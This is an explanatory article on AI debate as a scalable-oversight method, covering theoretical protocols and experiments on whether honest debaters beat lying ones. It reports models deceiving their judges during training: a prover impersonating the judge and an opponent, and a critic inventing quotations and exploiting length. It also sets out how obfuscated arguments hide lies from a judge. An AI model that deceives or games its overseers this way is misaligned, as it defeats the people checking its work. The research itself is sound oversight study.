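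In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a fast judge can check a single, untrusted prover on any problem in PSPACE by asking random questions, without a second debater like Bob. Protocols of this kind, called interactive proofs, need a mathematically exact description of the checking procedure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that they don't help with human judgement because nobody has such a description for a person. A person is a black box, which others can question but not inspect. Shamir's result no longer holds in general when the computation depends on a black box, but competing debaters can still make up for a weak judge.

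### Questioning a copy of the claimant

In a debate in ordinary language, a debater can also change what a word means between rounds. Suppose Alice wants a drug approved and claims that it is safe and that regulators should approve a safe drug for this disease. If Bob attacks the first claim by citing cases of liver damage, Alice says that by "safe" she meant that nobody died in the trial. If he attacks the second claim instead, she says that "safe" means free of serious side effects. She can defend both claims only by defining "safe" differently for each.

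*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, introduced a remedy from their 2019 research at OpenAI. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes how it works. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.

If Bob asks Alice's copy what "safe" means, the copy can't choose the definition that suits the current round. If it says "safe" means that nobody died, Bob can attack the claim that regulators should approve such a drug. If it says "safe" means no serious side effects, the liver cases refute the first claim. If Alice later gives a different definition, Bob can show the judge both. A liar therefore has to settle every detail in advance, as with a cryptographic commitment, or risk a contradiction.

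With a language model, the copy can be the same model with the later messages removed. Bob has to word his questions carefully, because if he asks whether "safe" allows for liver damage, the copy can guess which claim he is attacking. People can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano suggested that debates between humans use a teammate who has read only as far as the disputed statement.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes claims whose proofs are far too long to write down, as long as a judge could check any single line. Bob asks separate copies of Alice about different lines. No copy knows what the others have said, so their answers reliably fit together only if they all describe the same proof. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

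Barnes and Christiano also changed how judges score probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that honest estimates score better on average.

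### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

These repairs did not solve what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many hard parts that neither side can find the flaw, though both may know there is one.

One example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime. Suppose Alice says it is prime anyway and gives two supporting claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these is false. If he could reliably tell which in every round, he could factorise RSA-2048. He can only guess, and a wrong guess leaves him attacking a true claim.

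Alice can build such an argument for almost any false conclusion F. She picks a statement A that nobody can settle and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, her second claim is false if A is true, and her first claim is false if A is false. So exactly one of her claims is false, but nobody knows which.

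A dishonest debater can hide a false claim by splitting it repeatedly. To support any claim C, she picks a statement B whose truth is unknown and makes two new claims: "if B, then C" and "if 'if B, then C' is true, then C". If C is true, both new claims are true, and if C is false, exactly one of them is. If she starts with one false claim, after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which only one is false. Checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time. In this kind of debate, a lie takes almost no effort to keep up but a great deal to refute.

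A judge who distrusts every long argument whose flaws would be hard to find would also distrust some honest ones. Bob may have a correct proof that the primality test works, and Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake she can't locate. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could handle the RSA example, because Bob could explain that flaws in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of the number. They found it harder to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones in physics, where, as far as they could tell, they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long. Two that they wrote out had around 30 parts each, with less than half the tree expanded, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win.

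They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust roughly those conclusions whose full arguments the debaters could have written out and checked. This excludes much of what experts know. For example, a physicist who has worked on similar problems for years may be rightly 90% confident in an answer without being able to give an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

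### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limit in doubly-efficient debate, so called because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a human could judge, Bob names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps is false, and Bob can find it by going through them. For an argument of T steps, his work grows only slightly faster than T, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Alice can no longer use her RSA argument, because writing it out by trial division would take more than 10^300 lines.

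Human judges don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, several people rate the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

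This version works only if small errors in such estimates don't add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number K. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written collects about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because it tests whether Alice's estimate is off by more than one part in 600. A practical system would have to use a rougher test. The team also proved the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

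Writing everything out in advance is a lot of work for an honest claimant. A programmer, for example, would have to explain how every part of a program works, in enough detail to answer any objection. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided this work by having Alice expand only the parts that come up.

### Putting odds on each subclaim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to recursive debate and makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than having to say which one is false. Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

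*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer knows where they are. The reviewer can still say that no part of it is very likely to work.

A debate goes as follows:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
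3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these don't fit his earlier estimate, and Alice predicted the direction of the error, she earns a reward. If she predicted the wrong direction, she pays a penalty.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the main claim.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice wins or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the truth.

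Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold, and one is false. Neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which fits his view that her conclusion is wrong. Alice must then choose a subclaim. If she says Bob's 90% is too low and the judge settles it at once, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she would have to know which subclaim is false to gain on average.

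If Alice did know, she could always pick a true subclaim and gain 0.1. The protocol therefore requires Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving suggested that the two should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context.

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true, he can give each a 90% chance and insist that exactly one is false. Alice can pick any of them and gain 0.1. With 1,000 subclaims, Bob can give each a 99.9% chance. Each estimate is then almost right, so Alice gains only 0.001 even though Bob's conclusion is completely wrong.

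An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 1,000. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it and two thirds do, ρ is 4. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob out gains more than she lost earlier.

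The first version of the main theorem, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the original three authors on the corrected paper, dated 23 July 2026. The first definition used conditional probabilities, the chances that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, which ignore the other answers. The two can differ greatly. When exactly one of ten subclaims is false, each has a 90% marginal chance of being true, but the tenth has no chance once the first nine turn out to be true.

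Under the corrected theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument can earn a minimum reward whatever Bob does. For any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward down with a comparable amount of computation, though "comparable" is a loose term here because the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it.

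The technical work in the original version impressed Barnes, but she commented that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the title, which the 2026 version keeps, was somewhat misleading. Her main objection was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her own post. Those included honest physics arguments in which one mistake would undermine the whole argument, and such arguments are not stable.

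Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked why Barnes was not more persuaded, given that lies now lose whether or not an argument is stable, and instability hurts only honest claimants. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. She said a judge could already achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but nobody had managed to reject obfuscated arguments while accepting honest ones of the same form. Irving agreed with her overall assessment, and the Brown-Cohen and Irving post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

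### Making fragile arguments lose

Chen, Li and Xun, who had corrected the theorem, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob now checks how easily a few mistakes could overturn Alice's argument, rather than estimating probabilities as before. If the argument is sturdy enough, he picks one subclaim at random.

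Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet that test. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 fail it. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of picking one that fails.

If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support her, a single false paper is enough to overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Li and colleagues therefore let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once. With a sensitivity limit of 4, she has to claim at least 66 papers:

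| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest false ones if her claim is false | Chance that a random pick is false | Sensitivity | Result with a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 1.98 | Debate continues |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.58 | Debate continues |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.88 | Debate continues |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.45 | Alice loses |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | Alice loses |

The same idea works for arguments other than majority votes. Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be equivalent to the stability condition. A sensitive block is any set of subclaims whose answers, if all of them were wrong, would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which is zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block B add up to at least 1:

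Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, summing over the subclaims in B

The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1. Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. When Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so if the sensitivity is at most ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Every set of 17 of the 66 papers is a sensitive block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or 3.88. If Alice's conclusion also required that the drug be affordable, that subclaim could overturn the result on its own, so it would get a weight of 1 and raise the total to 4.88. Bob would check affordability about 20% of the time and a paper otherwise, so he would have at least a 20% chance of finding the problem wherever it was.

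The full protocol repeats this for d rounds:

1. Alice divides the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each is true. Her answers must imply the claim under a rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Bob picks a subclaim at random according to the weights, and it becomes the current claim.
4. After d rounds, a human judge decides the one claim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

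If Alice is lying, her first claim is false. In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, so after d rounds he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least ρ^−d. Running the debate O(ρ^d log n) times, where n is the length of the question, makes the chance of missing the lie very small. Checking every branch would take q^d judgements, where q is the number of subclaims per claim.

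With ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of exposing a lie. The chance of catching it rises to at least 95% after 191 debates and at least 99% after 293. Each debate needs one human judgement, while checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299. If Bob had no right to object and Alice could claim 50 of 99 in every round, the chance of exposing the lie in one debate would fall to 1 in 125,000.

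The penalty needed to deter Alice from lying depends on the number of debates. If she faces only one, earns nothing by honesty and loses nothing by lying unless she is exposed, the penalty for exposure has to be 63 times the gain. With 191 debates, even a small penalty is enough. Bob's task is the same as that of an auditor sampling a long record, and the sensitivity limit restricts arguments in which a single false entry would matter.

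### How strong the guarantee is

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each debater whatever the other does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and Bob can follow the same instructions against any liar. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

The prover-estimator protocol offers a weaker guarantee, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice fixes a strategy and Bob then works out the best response to it. Bob has a good response to every dishonest strategy, but a response that works against one may fail against another, and both players keep changing their strategies during training. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train for, though they report no experiment. Their guarantee also holds for each question separately,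 while the prover-estimator guarantee is an average over many questions and could allow Alice to lie successfully on a few.

Both guarantees assume the final human judgement is correct. If it is, a single loss proves that Alice lied or used a bad argument, because an honest Alice with a good argument never loses. But if the judge makes a random mistake once in 100 decisions, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. A designer would then have to count losses instead of relying on a single one. In 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 10 and a lying one at least 25 or so, a large enough difference to tell them apart. Repetition doesn't help if the judge is always wrong about the same kind of claim. The agreed rule can be wrong too, since most papers on a subject may share a mistake.

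Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose each step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker asks for m judgements. Some of the judgements can then be changed so that the conclusion flips, while the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of looking at any that changed. To be right with probability 1 − ε both before and after the change, the checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% chance of error, that is 58 judgements.

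This lower bound applies even if the checker sees the whole argument in advance and has an honest Bob to help. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't beat it. The human there makes only a few judgements, but Bob first has to read the whole written argument and predict how a human would judge each step, and those predictions count towards the bound too. The bound is for checkers that can only query human judgement as a black box. Shamir's interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the exact rules of the computation, but nobody can write down the exact rules of a person's judgement.

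### True claims that lose

The sensitivity limit makes some honest claimants lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support Alice, her conclusion is true under the agreed rule, but she loses if she reports that count. She could claim 66 to pass the test, but then 16 of her answers would be false, and Bob would pick one of them 24% of the time. She has to find a different argument or give up.

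The sensitivity limit most restricts arguments in which every step is necessary. A conclusion that depends on all of its q subclaims has a sensitivity of q, so with a limit of 4, Alice can use only four necessary subclaims at a time. She can divide a longer argument into four parts, and each part into four again, so three rounds allow 4³ = 64 necessary steps. But if one step is false, Bob has only a one in 64 chance of finding it, which is no better than picking a step at random.

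A mathematical proof with 17 million steps would need 13 rounds of this kind and tens of millions of debates, whereas a proof checker can check such a proof in half an hour. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that claimants prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would not help with the physics questions that Barnes and Christiano studied, where the arguments had many necessary steps but were in ordinary language.

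Some of those debaters may have chosen poor arguments. Barnes thinks they might have done better with several independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. But ten papers that analyse the same faulty data are no better than one, so the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, which is often unclear.

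Alice also has to know whether her own subclaims are true. Irving points out that rewriting arguments the way succinct proofs rewrite computations could make almost any of them look stable. But the new subclaims would be strange algebraic statements that Alice couldn't judge true or false, so she couldn't defend them honestly.

Barnes hopes for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would have found a flaw if one existed. Such a protocol would accept the proof that a primality test works, because mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but reject the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, because failing to find one is weak evidence that none exist. Li and colleagues suggest that progress may come from using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their own protocol does not use. Nobody has yet shown how Bob could prove to a judge that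 he would have noticed a mistake.

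## Measuring whether the honest side wins

The theorems about debate assume skilled players and a judge who correctly decides the last small point. In practice, debaters overlook flaws and judges make mistakes. Researchers therefore measure how often an honest debater beats a liar by holding debates on questions whose answers they already know.

### Setting up the test

A typical experiment goes as follows:

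1. Choose questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge probably can't, each with one right and one wrong answer.
2. Assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one. They are usually copies of the same model, so neither is more skilled.
3. Put the judge at a disadvantage, either by hiding evidence that the debaters can see or by choosing a weaker judge.
4. Hold the debate and record which answer the judge picks.
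5. Repeat with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and with no help at all.

Papers on debate call the single-adviser version consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles how people often use AI, asking one model and then having to decide whether to accept its answer.

If judges do better with debate than with no help, they learned something from the exchange. A high score alone may only mean that the questions were easy. If they also do better than with a single adviser, having an opponent helped, but perhaps only because the judges heard a case for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore also tests "double consultancy", in which the judge reads speeches for both sides but the speakers never reply to each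 other. Any gain from debate over double consultancy comes from refutation.

These comparisons don't show what will happen as AI systems improve. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie matters most when the debaters are more capable than their judge. To test it, an experimenter has to keep the judge and the questions the same, make both debaters more capable, and see whether the false answer wins less often. If the false answer wins more often, debate will become less reliable as models improve, even if it works well today.

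### What a lie earns

When every debate has one true side and one false side, the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins. In other setups, the judge's accuracy and the honest side's win rate can differ a great deal. Suppose two judges each review 100 answers, of which 80 are true. The first accepts every answer. The second rejects all 20 false answers, but also rejects 20 true ones, a quarter of the honest claims. Both judges are 80% accurate, even though only the first ever accepts a false answer.

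A study of claims about COVID-19 shows the difference in real data. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true, with help from either one or two copies of GPT-4o that had access to reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Combining the published results by whether the adviser was right gives these figures:

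| Arrangement | Judge is right | True side is believed | False side is believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 60% | 84% | 63% |
| Debate | 70% | 70% | 30% |

If an adviser scores 100 for being believed, a single adviser averaged 84 when telling the truth and 63 when lying. In a debate, the averages were 70 and 30. Debate more than halved the average score for lying, a much bigger change than the ten-point rise in accuracy suggests, but it also made it somewhat harder to get the truth accepted. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes rating oversight mechanisms by how much they favour truth-telling over deception, a measure it calls the agent score difference.

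Judges in the debate sessions were right 63.2% of the time before getting any help, and debate raised their accuracy by about seven points. A single adviser slightly lowered judges' accuracy. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and a single adviser was small enough to be chance. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o throughout, so their study does not show whether lying would have been harder for a better debater.

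### Early studies with hidden passages

Most of the field's founding studies used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge saw only the parts they quoted.

In the first attempts, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write debates of one or two turns for human judges, but the debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which also used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single human adviser. Many of the mistakes with single advisers happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

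When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with a single adviser, a difference too small to be meaningful. The humans were better debaters than GPT-4, so this is some evidence that debate works better with skilled debaters.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this more directly by making AI debaters more persuasive. Judges found the right answer more often as the debaters got better at winning, but less often when a single adviser became more persuasive. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, warns against reading much into the single-adviser result, because the AI judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time whatever the adviser argued. Arnesen and colleagues then trained a better-calibrated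 judge and used matches between debaters to train them to win. Judge accuracy again rose as the debaters improved.

When debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge, lying became harder as debaters became more capable. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to tasks without such a passage, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. It mostly used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, with weaker models among the judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. But where nothing was hidden from them, they did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. Stronger debaters still raised the judge's accuracy, though by less than in the earlier work.

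### When the judge can see everything

More recent studies have tried to explain these mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution.

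The experiment tested five pairs of debater and judge models. In one pair, the debaters ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, and the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%. For this pair and two others, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, debate made no difference.

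In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, so it had nothing useful to add. The judges also often stopped checking for themselves. Without a critic, one judge, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge summarised the critic's claims instead. Adding a critic can therefore remove a check that the judge would otherwise have made.

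In the pairs where debate helped, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the later exchanges changed at most 6% of verdicts. One short criticism was usually enough, which is encouraging for anyone who wants refutation to take little effort.

However, nobody in this experiment was trying to lie. The proposer gave its own best solution, and the critic was free to agree. The wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, which are probably easier to expose than a falsehood built to survive questioning. Debate helped the three most capable pairs, but the judges in those pairs were also more capable, so better debaters may not be the reason. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' rewritten version of their account, says that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

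Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did have debaters argue for assigned falsehoods. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges were either people or other AI models, and none of them had hidden evidence to contend with. They gave an answer before the debate and another one after it:

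| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. The people started lower because the researchers chose them so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. A separate group of people who talked to a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

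The improvement among people is less certain than it looks. About 92 people judged a debate alone, and 57.6% of their judgements were right. A group that size guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Their score before the debate may also have been low by chance, which would exaggerate the improvement. But a second group, who read debates and then discussed them with each other, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Across both groups, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were right, which is hard to explain by luck.

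Designers who use human judges can get more accurate verdicts by combining the judges' votes. When Carro and colleagues weighted a group's votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judges who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time, so a system could accept their verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

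The study also includes a result that its authors think could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and instructed some to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. The copies read a debate and then discussed it. A copy alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

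This is weak evidence against the claim because the copies were judges discussing a verdict, and nothing rewarded them for exposing an error. The difference was also not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the copies' confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where lone or outnumbered judges corrected a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and gave up a right one 11.1% of the time. The practical lesson is to avoid filling a panel with copies of one model.

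*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to vary the debaters' ability. Its debates used questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The debaters' success stayed flat as their general ability rose, while the judge's success rose with its own ability. So lying became neither easier nor harder when both debaters were more able, but it became harder when the judge was better. This is less than Irving and colleagues hoped for, but it would still allow a good judge to keep up with persuasive debaters, provided the debaters really do oppose each other.

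### Debaters trained to win

A model that is only told to argue for a falsehood may do it badly. Reinforcement learning tests debate harder, because a trick that fools the judge earns the model a reward, which makes the model more likely to use it again.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles. Alice solved competition mathematics problems, and Bob argued that her solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

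For comparison, Alice also trained without an opponent, and she soon learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. She also used an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

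With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the impersonation trick, and the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can prevent lies from being rewarded as both sides learn. But the judge's performance only held steady, so the experiment shows that lying stopped getting easier, not that it got harder.

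Bob also lied. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every debate because length impressed the judge. The researchers had to cap his criticisms at 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, training debaters will by default produce a critic who exploits the judge. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

When the judge was weakened by having to answer briefly and without reasoning first, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply helped this judge considerably, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge. A designer with a weak judge should therefore let the accused side respond.

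Bob received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, so instructing him to be an honest critic did not change what he learned. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. He improved slowly, even though a separate experiment showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Being able to recognise a false claim is not enough to refute it if the judge does not respond to good reasons.

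Kenton and colleagues describe two related projects from 2026 that had similar results. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many criticisms and keeping the most successful. Having a critic helped, but selecting the most successful criticisms added little.

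The prover-estimator protocol, in which Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, has been tested once with trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the players settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but they trained only a one-billion-parameter model, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability. They also trained Bob on a stronger model's verdict about every subclaim, whereas the protocol has a judge decide only the last one. The trial shows that the protocol is hard to run with a tiny model, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable liar could beat it.

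### Cross-examination in court

Bob's bluffs worked because a judge can mistake pressure for refutation. Courts face the same problem with witnesses. In experiments by the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, cross-examination led children to change correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* reports that children were 85% accurate when interviewed appropriately and 59% accurate under suggestive questions, though those who corrected the interviewer did better. Even questions that aren't hostile can have this effect. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) found that four- and five-year-olds were more likely to change an answer when the person asking again seemed to know the right one. Adults are less easily swayed by suggestive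 or complicated questions, according to *Developmental Considerations*, a study of how defence attorneys question children. Still, a witness who gives way under questioning may have been right the first time. A judge should give weight to what the questions bring out, such as a conflict with a document, and very little to the wavering itself.

### Questions to which nobody has the answer

Reading-comprehension passages suit an honest debater unusually well because the answer is in the passage, both debaters have read it, and a single sentence may settle the question. A quotation can serve as a certificate, as long as the judge can trust that it is genuine. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of the benefit came from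 debaters finding evidence for a judge who couldn't read it.

Debaters arguing about an unsolved problem have no passage to quote. It may be that neither knows which answer is true, so an experimenter could not assign one of them the honest side. Two copies of the same model may share a mistaken belief that neither challenges. A long technical argument can also contain a flaw that nobody can find, like the false claim about the factors of RSA-2048. An undetectable flaw is much less likely when the debate is about a passage of a few thousand words.

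The experiments on mathematics and logic come closer to this situation, because the debaters had to work out the answers themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 60.5% of the logic puzzles it debated. But those puzzles have definite answers that a critic can check against examples. Kenton and colleagues caution that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions without a clear right answer.

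The accuracy figures all come from questions with known answers, because scoring the judges requires them. A company using debate on open research questions would depend on its critic to recognise errors that the judge cannot. Debate did not improve the judge's accuracy in the two pairs of models where the critic lacked this advantage.

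## What models learn when lying earns nothing in training

A fine deters a consultancy from lying because someone there can calculate that a lie would cost more than it brings in. Rewards can change a language model's behavior without any such calculation. In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. The model may also represent the reward and aim for it, but the procedure doesn't require this.

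In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this procedure teaches a model to bluff. They asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer that the function had a bug and give an input that made it fail, which a program could check. It could also answer "correct", which no test can confirm and which earned a fixed reward even on buggy functions.

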